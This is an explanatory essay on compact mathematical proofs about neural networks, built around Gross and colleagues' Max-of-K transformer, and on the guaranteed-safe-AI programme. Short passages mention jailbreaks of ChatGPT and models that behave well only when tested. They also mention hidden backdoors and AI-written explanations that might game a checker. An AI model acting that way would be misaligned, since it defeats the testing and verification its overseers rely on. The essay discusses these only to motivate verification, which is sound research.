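# Can proof-based standards for interpretability help make frontier AI models safe?

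## What a proof about a neural network claims

A proof-based standard for interpretability requires an explanation of how a neural network works to be good enough to yield a short mathematical proof about what the network does. Researchers have met this standard for very small networks, but nobody has met it for frontier models, which are among the largest and most capable AI systems of the day. People who work on such proofs disagree about whether anyone will, and some think the work was never mainly about frontier models.

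### Networks, weights and explanations

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in layers. The computer turns an input into a list of numbers, combines them by multiplication and addition with a much longer list of numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and repeats these steps until it produces an output. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples in whatever direction improves the output. A large language model has billions of weights, and no programmer chooses them or writes down the method the network ends up using. Once training stops, the weights are fixed, so the network is a definite mathematical object, and one can try to prove theorems about it as about any other function.

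Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Attention heads then move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much to draw on each earlier one and copies information in those proportions. A final set of weights converts the result into one score per vocabulary token, and the token with the highest score is the prediction. Most transformers also have layers that process each position separately. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues left those layers out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and trained transformers with a single attention head to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. In an example from Gross's talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic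 Interpretability*, the input is 40, 62, 3, 0, and the model's score for 62 is 32.6, against 16.8 for the neighbouring answer 61.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe the algorithm a network runs by working back from its weights. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah likens it to reverse engineering a compiled program without the source code. For the four-number model, the whole description is that the head draws mostly on the larger numbers and copies what it draws on. Such a description is always a simplification. The real weights depart from it in thousands of small ways, and a proof has to establish whether those departures matter, because nobody can tell by looking.

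### The theorem

Nearly all the work on compact proofs aims at theorems of one shape. Take a model M, a probability distribution D over inputs, and a score f that rates the model's output on an input. The theorem is then

E[f(x, M(x))] ≥ b, with x drawn from D.

In words, the model's average score over the inputs in D is at least b. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the model's accuracy, and b = 0.95 means that the model gets at least 95% of inputs right, weighted by their probability under D. Gross and colleagues used accuracy and gave every input the same probability, but f can be any property that someone can define formally. It is easy to define "picks the largest number" this way and very hard to define "does no harm".

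The template differs from older results in two ways. It concerns one particular set of weights, whereas much of learning theory bounds what a training procedure will tend to produce. It also covers all of D, while most formal verification of neural networks has dealt with local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input do not change the answer. Other theorems about trained networks are possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for instance, presents algorithms, tested on vision models, that find a circuit (a part of a network responsible for some behaviour) and certify that it agrees with the full network across a continuous region of inputs. This guarantees that the circuit is faithful to the full network in that region, but the full network may still be wrong.

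The bound is certain, but it applies to average performance. A model with a proven accuracy of 99.9% may still fail on one input in a thousand, and the theorem does not identify which inputs.

### Why a false explanation cannot produce a false bound

Each proof has two parts. The first is a computer program that takes in a model's weights and returns a number, and the second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's true average score. Running the program on the model of interest gives b, and the proof consists of the record of this run and the argument. Since the argument is tiny compared with the weights, Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the amount of computation in the run. They count this in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) or describe how fast it grows with the size of the model and the input. They don't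 count the time spent studying the network, so a compact proof is quick to check but may have taken months to find.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) use a program they call a verifier, which takes a network's weights and, as a separate input, a written-out interpretation of them. They require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it must return a valid lower bound on the network's accuracy whatever interpretation it receives.

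Suppose a network is right 60% of the time and someone supplies an interpretation that implies it is right 99% of the time. A program that simply accepted the interpretation would return 99%, and the "theorem" would be false. A sound verifier uses the interpretation only as a hint about how to organise the calculation. The one that Wu and colleagues built constructs an idealised network from the interpretation and calculates the right answer's lead over the runner-up in that network. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts the real network as right only where the lead is too large for those differences to overturn. If the interpretation is nonsense, the differences are large and few leads are large enough, so the lower bound on accuracy is low, perhaps zero, but still correct.

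Soundness matters for the hope of automating interpretability because the source of an explanation need not be trustworthy. Jason Gross, who led the 2024 work, told Daniel Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that one reason to care about proofs is to give a very powerful optimiser a target that it cannot game. It is hard to know how far to believe an AI system's plausible English labels for another network's neurons, but anyone can check a proof the system produces and grade it by its length and the bound it establishes.

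### Checking everything, and checking nothing

Two proofs are always available, and neither requires understanding the network. The first proves only that accuracy is at least 0%. It requires no computation, but it is worthless because it holds for every model. Such a bound is called vacuous. The second uses brute force, running the model on every input in D and recording the results. The bound is then perfectly tight, because b equals the true average, but the proof is as long as it could reasonably be.

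A straight line joins these two on a plot of accuracy bound against computation. For example, running the model on half of the inputs, all ones it gets right, and counting the other half as failures proves that its accuracy is at least 50%, using half the computation needed to check every input. Gross treats this line as the baseline for a proof with "no understanding". An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that beats this baseline, with a higher bound for the same computation or the same bound for less.

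A proof can be shorter than brute force if one calculation covers many inputs. The 2024 paper's companion post describes brute force as treating every input as a separate case. A shorter proof sorts the inputs into groups, approximates the model's behaviour on each group with something easier to compute, and bounds the worst result possible within the group. If the order of the inputs has almost no effect on the four-number model, for example, all orderings of the same numbers can share a case. The proof assigns whatever the explanation leaves out the most damaging value it could have, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Good explanations suggest groups within which the model behaves nearly uniformly, so assuming the worst loosens the bound only slightly.

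None of this is necessary for a model small enough to run on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers in each of 4 positions, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and Gross says running them all takes a minute or so. But each added position multiplies the number of inputs by the size of the vocabulary. With 20 positions instead of 4, the same check at the same speed would take more than 10²³ years.

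A language model has far too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an input of 1,000 positions, which is modest by current standards, there are 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4,699. A machine that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them, so no foreseeable improvement in hardware would make checking them all feasible.

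Almost all of those inputs are gibberish, so D could be limited to text a model will plausibly receive. If D is a fixed collection of documents, brute force is possible in principle (Gross calls the cost of running a large model on all the text it would ever see "obscenely expensive"), but the theorem then covers only those documents. Developers in practice sample from a wider distribution, which takes little compute. The resulting estimate is probably close to the true average, provided that later inputs come from the same distribution, but sampling can easily miss a rare input on which the model behaves very badly. A proof over a large D needs a substitute for checking every input, and the proposal is to use mechanistic understanding.

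### Network, output, surrounding system

The theorems discussed so far are about the trained network itself. Much of the discussion of provably safe AI concerns theorems about something else, and the two are easy to confuse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof that "the AI system (or its output)" meets a specification, and Filan told Gross that he found the proposal ambiguous on this point.

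A proof about an output is a proof about a program or plan that an AI system has written. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect that the powerful software people deploy with proofs attached will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, describes a process in which a human writes the specification, an AI system writes both the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, and a checker of about 300 lines of Python confirms the proof. The network that wrote the code can be completely opaque, so interpretability is optional, though Tegmark and Omohundro would also use it to convert what a network has learned into ordinary code. The approach works only for tasks that can be put into code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)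 gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother.

A proof about the surrounding system covers the AI model and the hardware and software between it and the world. Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a system in which the AI does not act directly. A layer first verifies its outputs against a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a guarantee can hold even if the AI system remains uninterpretable.

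Evidence about one of these objects transfers poorly to the others. Tegmark's group is working on a formally verified messaging app. Finishing it would be a real achievement, but it would be almost no evidence about whether anyone can prove an accuracy bound for a language model. Similarly, if compact proofs never get beyond toy networks, the prospects for verified code won't change. When asked which target makes more sense for people who want guarantees about behaviour, Gross himself chose the outputs.

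### Four views

Researchers have drawn four different conclusions about what proofs are for.

- Dalrymple and colleagues, like Tegmark and Omohundro, hold that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI, and that such systems should come with formal guarantees.
- Gross now sees proofs mainly as a test of explanations, worked out on small models, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise presents them as a way to grade explanations that researchers have obtained by other methods.
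- The Alignment Research Center, a research group that funded the first compact proofs, looks to replace proof with heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate of a network's behaviour and remain open to revision when someone points out structure they missed.
- Others think that the effort belongs elsewhere, among them Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but denies that building it is a substitute for working on AI safety.

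## How the first compact proofs were built and what they showed

People on every side of the question base arguments on the four-number transformer. Gross and colleagues wanted the simplest setting for testing whether one can reason formally about a network's behaviour with less computation than running it on every input. Engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, none comparable to a large transformer, so starting small was the only realistic choice. Gross and colleagues presented the results at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

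They call the task Max-of-K, where K is how many numbers the input contains. The main experiment uses K = 4, the longest input for which the brute-force proof was computationally feasible. That proof gives each model's exact accuracy, so they can measure how far below it the bound from each shorter proof falls.

### What the trained models do

Each model has one layer and represents each number as a vector with 32 entries. The sizes of its matrices imply a total of 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds. Each copy saw 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences, and training took under an hour on a single processor. On average, the trained models are right on 99.92% of all inputs.

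A model this simple comes apart cleanly. Only the prediction at the last position counts, so the head has to decide just once how to divide its attention among the four positions. The model's score for a candidate answer is then a sum of two terms:

score = (attention-weighted average of what each position contributes by copying) + (what the last number contributes directly)

The second term comes from the direct path, a route by which the last number's vector also reaches the output without passing through the head. Every step except the one that turns attention scores into proportions is matrix multiplication, so one can multiply out the weights along each route and write the result as a table. Three of the tables are large, with 64 rows and 64 columns each. The attention table holds the head's score for each number it might attend to, given each possible last number. The copying table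 holds the amount that attending to a given number adds to the score of each of the 64 answers, and the direct-path table holds the amount that the last number adds to those scores directly. Two small tables record the effect of a number's position in the sequence.

Gross and colleagues read the algorithm off these tables for one model and then checked summary statistics on all 151. The rows of the attention table are nearly identical, so the last number hardly affects where the head attends. The scores climb steadily along each row, by 1.236 on average for each step up in the attended number. Softmax turns scores into proportions by exponentiating them, and exp(1.236) is about 3.44, so a number receives about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it. The largest number in the input gets about 12 times as much attention as the second largest if the two are 62 and 60, and more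 than 200,000 times as much if they are 62 and 52.

In almost every row of the copying table, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so attending to 62 raises the score of 62 more than that of any other answer. Entries off the diagonal are on average about 21.7 lower than the diagonal entry in their row. Copying fails for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000. The direct path and the position tables contribute little.

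### Assuming the worst about the rest

Interpretability researchers usually test whether part of a network is unimportant by ablating it, which means overwriting its values and checking whether performance drops. When Gross and colleagues set the position part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This is good evidence that the part doesn't matter, but it proves nothing about the original model, whose position scores are not zero.

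Pessimal ablation turns the test into a proof by using the most damaging values possible. If the model still gets an input right under those values, it also gets it right under the real ones. The position part of the copying step is an easy example. Its effect on any answer's score is an attention-weighted average of four table entries, so it can't exceed the largest entry. The proof uses that largest entry for every input, as if all the attention went to the most harmful position. Because the entries are tiny, this overstates the effect only slightly.

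The same idea makes the bound useless if applied carelessly. The copying of numbers is also a weighted average, and its worst case puts all the attention on the most harmful number and none on the largest one. A head that did this would get nearly everything wrong, so the proven accuracy would be 0%. A useful proof therefore has to limit the bad cases it considers to ones near what the head could really do. Even then, a case may combine the numbers' contributions from one division of attention with the positions' contributions from another, although no real input does so. Gross and colleagues call such cases relaxed inputs, and they choose them so that a small number of checks covers every real input.

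### From 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

The mathematical part of the brute-force proof is one line long, because the number it computes is the accuracy by definition.

The next proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It needs the separation into tables and a theorem about the kind of averages that attention computes, but it uses little of the explanation about attending and copying.

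In the input (10, 50, 30, 20), the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. The model is right if it gives 50 a higher score than every wrong answer. If we leave position effects aside for now, Gross and colleagues' proof shows that each wrong answer's score relative to 50 on this input lies between its relative scores on two simpler inputs, (10, 50, 10, 20) and (30, 50, 30, 20). So if a wrong answer scores lower than the correct one on both simpler inputs, it must also score lower on the original. The direct path doesn't break this argument, because it depends only on the last number, which is 20 in all three inputs.

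Repeating this replacement reduces any input to pure sequences, the paper's term for sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The proof accounts for position by assuming the worst position in the copying step, as above, and the worst order of the numbers in the attention step. A further theorem shows that the worst order keeps equal numbers together, which leaves only two arrangements to check.

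The proof needs fewer checks because each one can help cover many inputs. For example, when the largest number is 50 and the last is 20, there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences in which one of the first three numbers is 50 and the other two are smaller. The proof checks each of the 50 possible smaller values by putting it in both of those positions. If 48 values pass, the model is right on every sequence in which both positions hold any of those 48 values, whether or not they match. The proof therefore counts 3 × 48² = 6,912 correct answers after only 50 checks. It treats the other 588 sequences as failures, though the model may well get most of them right.

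Over all choices of largest and last number, the proof needs about 179,000 checks instead of 16.8 million. Each check also takes little computation, because the proof computes the tables once and looks up the entries it needs. On average, the proof establishes an accuracy of at least 95.31%, using about 2²⁵ (34 million) floating-point operations. Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2⁴⁷, about four million times as many.

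### Proofs that cannot look at every triple

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the cube is 125 trillion, so the cubic proof would still take a lot of compute for a model that handled text. The remaining 100 strategies in the paper are sub-cubic. They use only pairs of numbers, rather than looping over every combination of a largest, a last and a third number. With this restriction, the proofs begin to need an account of what the model does.

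The first shortcut is to stop checking third numbers one at a time. Attention falls off exponentially, so numbers well below the largest barely influence the result, and one worst case can stand for all of them. The proof sets a gap for each combination of the largest number, the last number, and the count of numbers smaller than the largest. If the largest number is 50 and the gap is 3, one check covers every sequence whose other numbers are each either 50 or at most 47. The proof counts any sequence containing a 48 or 49 as a failure.

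Small gaps suffice in the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely because a smaller number affects the scores much less when it is further from the largest. At worst, a number just below the largest typically shifts the scores by about 13 in favour of a wrong answer, while copying the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. When the numbers are 4 apart, the shift is only about 0.3. The gaps are mostly between 1 and 5, and the proof does not cover sequences that fall inside them, which make up about 6.9% of all inputs.

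For a model this small, finding the best gaps for the short proof took more computing time than the brute-force proof with the simple search that Gross and colleagues used, though they think the search would be easy to speed up. The search doesn't count towards the proof's length, because a checker only needs the finished list of gaps.

#### The mean+diff trick

The next difficulty is that quantities in the calculation share variables. Suppose the right answer's lead over a rival is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where x is the last number, y the largest number and z the rival answer. The model makes no errors if the smallest possible lead is positive. Finding the exact minimum means trying every triple, which takes too many steps for a sub-cubic proof. Minimising f and g separately requires trying only pairs, but it allows y to take one value in f and another in g.

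A made-up example with two values for each variable shows the damage.

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f when x = 1 | 9 | 0 |
| f when x = 2 | 11 | 0 |
| average of f over x | 10 | 0 |
| g when z = 1 | −7 | 2 |
| g when z = 2 | −6 | 3 |

The true minimum of f + g is 2, at both y = 1 (9 − 7) and y = 2 (0 + 2). Taken separately, f has a minimum of 0 at y = 2, and g has a minimum of −7 at y = 1. Adding these minima gives a lower bound of −7, which is correct but too weak to rule out a wrong answer.

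The mean+diff trick moves the average of f into the other term. For each y, it adds the average of f over x to g, then takes the minimum over y and z. The candidates are 10 − 7 = 3 and 0 + 2 = 2, so the minimum is 2. Subtracting the most that f can drop below its average, which is 1 (9 against 10), gives a bound of 2 − 1 = 1. This bound is below the true minimum, but it is positive and can be computed without checking any triple.

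The bound holds whatever f and g are. It is tight when f depends mainly on y and only slightly on x, and expecting that requires knowing something about the model. The real proofs average over the last number of the input, which according to the interpretation has little influence on attention or on the direct path. Because this belief about which parts of the model vary is correct, adding the trick to the basic sub-cubic proof raises the average accuracy bound by 35 percentage points, from 0.349 to 0.702, with no measurable increase in computation.

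#### Replacing the attention table with two lists

The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the full attention table. To avoid this, Gross and colleagues approximate it with a table of rank one, in which every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Two lists of 64 numbers then replace 4,096 entries. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition writes any table as a sum of rank-one tables, each with a singular value that measures its size. In the attention table, the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. The row list is almost constant and the column list increases with the attended number, so in the rank-one table attention depends on how large that number is.

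A proof must also account for the remainder. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the attention proportions unchanged, so the proof only needs an upper limit on the differences within a row. Calculating those differences exactly would require multiplying out the matrices, which the approximation is meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues instead use an estimate that takes less computation, which they call the max row-diff trick. For a row of a product AB, they multiply the absolute value of each entry in A's row by the spread (largest minus smallest entry) of the matching row of B, then add the results. If A's row is (2, −1) and B's rows are (0, 3) and (0, 1), the estimate is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The product row is (0, 5), which has a spread of 5. The estimate is never too small, but it can be too large because it ignores cancellation between positive and negative terms.

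They treat the direct path the same way. There are ten ways to bound the remainder of the attention table, five ways to handle the direct path, and the choice of whether to use mean+diff, which makes 100 sub-cubic strategies. The brute-force and cubic proofs bring the total to 102.

### The results

The table lists the main strategies, where v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the input length (4) and d is the model width (32). The proven accuracies are averages over the 151 models, with standard deviations. The last column shows a measure explained below.

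| Proof | Cost grows as | Proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 0.675 ± 0.035 | 2²² | 2¹² |
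| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.633 ± 0.062 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 0.610 ± 0.060 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest attention bound | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.316 ± 0.037 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Cheapest attention and direct-path bounds | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.283 ± 0.036 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof is a clear success. It proves an accuracy less than five percentage points below what brute force proves, using about one four-millionth of the computation. By the same estimates, a brute-force run stopped after 2²⁵ operations could prove an accuracy of only about 0.00002%.

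The trade-off then gets much worse. Moving from the cubic proof to the best sub-cubic one cuts computation by a further factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points. The proofs lower in the table, which use the rank-one approximation, save no visible computation for a model this size, since all need 2²¹ or 2²² operations. Gross and colleagues call them more compact because the computation for particular steps grows more slowly with model size. In the last row, for example, the computation needed to check attention and the direct path grows only with v × d, in proportion to the number of weights involved. But the copying table still takes v²d computation in every sub-cubic proof, because the researchers found no more efficient way to bound it, so the leading term would remain even for a large model.

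The most compact proof has an average bound of 0.283. Even when the researchers pushed a true description of the model as far as they could, it certified little more than a quarter of the inputs the model gets right. The rest were lost to worst-case allowances for what the description omits. The bound also depends heavily on how the proof limits this remainder. Limiting the remainder of the attention table by its largest singular value, instead of using the max row-diff trick, lowers the bound from 0.675 to 0.284. The corresponding change to the direct path lowers it from 0.633 to 0.00000338, which is about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million.

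The same proof strategies also work on longer inputs. Gross and colleagues applied them to another 604 models, trained on five, ten and twenty numbers, including a set with a vocabulary of 128. For twenty numbers, they estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, while they estimate the true accuracy at 99.5% by sampling. The bound is 94.1% for five numbers and 91.4% for ten. The best sub-cubic bound falls to 56.1% at twenty numbers. These proofs demonstrate the method's usefulness better than the four-number proofs do, because they give guarantees that nobody could obtain by enumeration.

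### Does a better explanation give a better proof?

Gross and colleagues conclude from the experiment that shorter proofs require and provide more mechanistic understanding, and that more faithful understanding gives tighter bounds. The evidence for these general conclusions is weaker than the evidence that the proofs work.

To test the first claim, they needed to measure how much understanding a proof uses. They did this with the proof's unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if everything the proof assumes about structure were true. Fewer unexplained dimensions mean more understanding. The brute-force proof treats the model as a black box that assigns 64 scores to each of 64⁴ inputs, so the count is 64⁵, or 2³⁰. The cubic proof assumes the model separates into tables but treats each table as a black box. The three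 large tables and two small ones have 12,800 entries in total, which is the reported 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. If a rank-one pattern describes the attention table, most of that table's entries no longer count.

Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to need fewer operations. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive. Most of it comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic group. Within the sub-cubic group, the number of unexplained dimensions is always 2¹² or 2¹³ and doesn't closely track the number of operations. The two quantities also aren't independent, because a proof that works through fewer table entries will generally have fewer unexplained dimensions and need fewer operations. Some correlation would therefore appear even if the measure captured nothing a person would call understanding.

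The parts of the proof that couldn't be shortened offer a better argument for the link between understanding and proof length. Gross and colleagues could shorten the checks on attention and on the direct path because they knew a simple pattern in each. They couldn't find a bound on the copying table that took little computation. They could describe what that table does, but not how its matrices combine to do it with only 32 dimensions for 64 numbers. One such case proves little, but it is what we would expect if shortening a proof depends on understanding the model.

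For the second claim, they held the type of proof fixed and compared models. The rank-one description of attention is nearly exact in some of the 151 models and rougher in others. They measured this by the ratio between the two largest singular values of the attention table, where a higher ratio means a more faithful description. The ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130. For the class of proofs that bounds the remainder by its largest singular value, they plotted the ratio against the proven bound as a fraction of the model's true accuracy. A straight line fits with R² = 0.41, so differences in the ratio account for 41% of the variation in that fraction between models.

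This relationship is moderate, and the class of proofs was selected as the one in which it is clearest. On the fitted line, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raises the bound by about 2.6 points. The same fit on the other sets of models gives R² values of 0.37 for five numbers, 0.23 for ten, 0.42 for ten with the larger vocabulary, and 0.22 for twenty. The direction is the same in every set, which is some evidence for the relationship. However, these proofs lower the bound according to the largest singular value of the remainder, which is closely tied to the second singular value of the full table, so a model with a higher ratio gets a smaller deduction almost by construction. The comparison shows only that this kind of faithfulness improves the bound in this kind of proof. The doubling of the bound by mean+diff is arguably stronger evidence for the general claim, because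 there a specific piece of knowledge about the model improved the proof with the amount of computation held fixed.

Across all strategies, regardless of proof type, the relationship reverses, and more understanding goes with worse bounds. Gross and colleagues recognise this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. They attribute the reversal to compression, because using more understanding means compressing the model further, which loses information unless the model fits the description exactly. They also suggest that loose bounds may reveal gaps in what interpretability researchers currently understand. The experiment can't show which is right, because nobody knows how tight a bound the best possible short explanation would give.

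### Limits of the experiment

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is small. Their models have no MLPs (the layers that process each position separately) and no layer normalisation, which rescales vectors between steps. Both are nonlinear, so a model that contains them doesn't separate into a handful of fixed tables as these models do. The task is also artificial.

The proofs treat the model's arithmetic as exact, whereas a computer rounds every result. Gross and colleagues say existing methods should be able to bound the difference, but they leave this to future work. The paper proves the theorem behind the cubic strategy in detail but only sketches parts of the sub-cubic argument. Because the proofs handle inputs in groups, one can reweight the bounds for a distribution other than the uniform one, but the result may be poor if the likely inputs fall in groups to which the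 proof devoted little computation.

Another limitation is that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew the algorithm from ordinary interpretability work when they designed the strategies. Some of the strategies did yield small facts about the models. For example, replacing each row of the direct-path table with the average row barely changes the bound, so the direct path hardly depends on the last number. Gross and colleagues suggest that one could go further by running many strategies on a model and inferring from the most successful ones where its structure lies.

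The proofs didn't need everything the researchers knew about the model. The rank-one step uses the fact that one pattern dominates the attention table, and it would work equally well if the pattern had no simple meaning. The most informative part of the human explanation is that the pattern is uniform across last numbers and increases with size, but Gross and colleagues note that they could meet their limits on proof length without using this fact. They conclude that an automated search for compact proofs under the same limits couldn't be expected to find it.

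## The view that powerful AI should come with proofs

The proofs about the four-number transformer establish how often a network gets one small task right. Dalrymple and colleagues want much broader guarantees about what a powerful AI system will do once it acts in the world. They call the family of approaches that pursue this goal "guaranteed safe AI." The seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers in AI, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. They propose that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, as makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already do.

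### What testing leaves open

AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into behaving badly. Developers can fix the failures that testers find, but finding none doesn't show that the model is safe, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months.

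Test results carry over to deployment only if the inputs are similar. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but only among drivers like those in the test. People may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Test results are much weaker evidence if someone is deliberately looking for bad inputs, because the attacker may be better at searching than the testers were. They also don't carry over if the AI system can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in tests. In the extreme case, someone plants a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

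If a property is proved for every input, attackers cannot find a violation that testers missed. Developers also do not need to trust whoever wrote the proof, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider the main attraction of proofs. With a sound verifier, a developer could use proofs even from an AI system it suspects of being hostile, because no system can prove a false statement, however intelligent it is.

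Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers calculate loads and add safety margins without proving that a bridge cannot fall.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation somewhere, and a powerful enough adversary may find it.

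This argument is weaker than it seems because it doesn't limit the proof's length. The only proof for a finite machine might be a check of every case, which means about 10^4,699 inputs for the language model in the earlier example. A developer who looks for a proof and fails can't tell whether the system is unsafe or the proof is too long to find. The argument supports designing systems so that short proofs exist, but it gives no reason to expect a short proof for an already trained system.

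### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world model is right.

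The theorem about the four-number transformer needed no world model because its score f depended only on the input and the output. If f is to rate an output's effects on the world, someone must supply a mathematical model of those effects.

No mathematical model of the world is exact, so Dalrymple and colleagues want theirs to express both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which applies where nobody can justify a probability, as with much human behaviour. In the Knightian case, the model can list a set of things a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe whichever one happens. This is like pessimal ablation applied to the world instead of the weights, and it has the same drawback. The more possibilities the model allows, the more bad cases the proof has to cover, and the less it can establish.

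Errors in the world model also accumulate over time. Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again.

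They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. At level 8, the verifier gives a formula for how much a finite run has left uncovered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold, relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires a proof that a human can read and follow. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the program that checks them. A proof can therefore be far too long for a human to read, provided it is short enough for a computer to process.

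### A login screen and a chatbot

Tegmark and Omohundro offer computer access as a property that is "quite easy" to specify. One way to write it is:

For every sequence of inputs s and every account u, if the machine grants access to u after receiving s, then s contains a valid credential for u.

Every term in the specification refers to the machine's inputs and internal states, so there is little room to dispute what counts as a violation. The hard part is writing software that meets the specification and proving that it does. Even then, the guarantee covers only what the specification mentions, so a thief who types in a stolen password doesn't violate it. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want verified hardware underneath the verified software.

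The requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice is hard to specify. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who receives it, what they do with it and many other facts, so a specification in terms of outcomes needs a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then they need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, which nobody has for a black box. They could also forbid something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a system that optimises hard against such a proxy will tend to find cases where harm occurs without it (Goodhart's law). People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, so no definition would satisfy everyone.

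Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties. They argue that most approaches to AI safety must at some point formalise what a system should do, and that AI can help by proposing specifications and generating cases where two candidate specifications differ. They also suggest specifying the safety of the whole system when the correct behaviour of its parts is hard to define. For example, nobody can formally define what counts as recognising a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to state.

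Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety to seem feasible. She recommends the approach for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Leaving out conversation is a large concession, since it is among the main uses of frontier models. A compact proof about a chatbot's weights wouldn't avoid this problem, because its score f would need the same definition of harm.

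### Where interpretability comes in

Interpretability could contribute to this programme in several ways, and only one of them requires proofs about the weights of a large model.

Gross and colleagues took that direct route with their transformers. Dalrymple and colleagues give interpretability a smaller role in reasoning about networks directly, suggesting that it might strengthen a safety case built on tests. If engineers know that two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and fail independently, they can conclude that both fail together at most once in n² uses. The same arithmetic might apply inside a single network if interpretability could break it into parts of this kind. This would give a better estimate, but somebody would have to justify the assumption that the parts fail independently.

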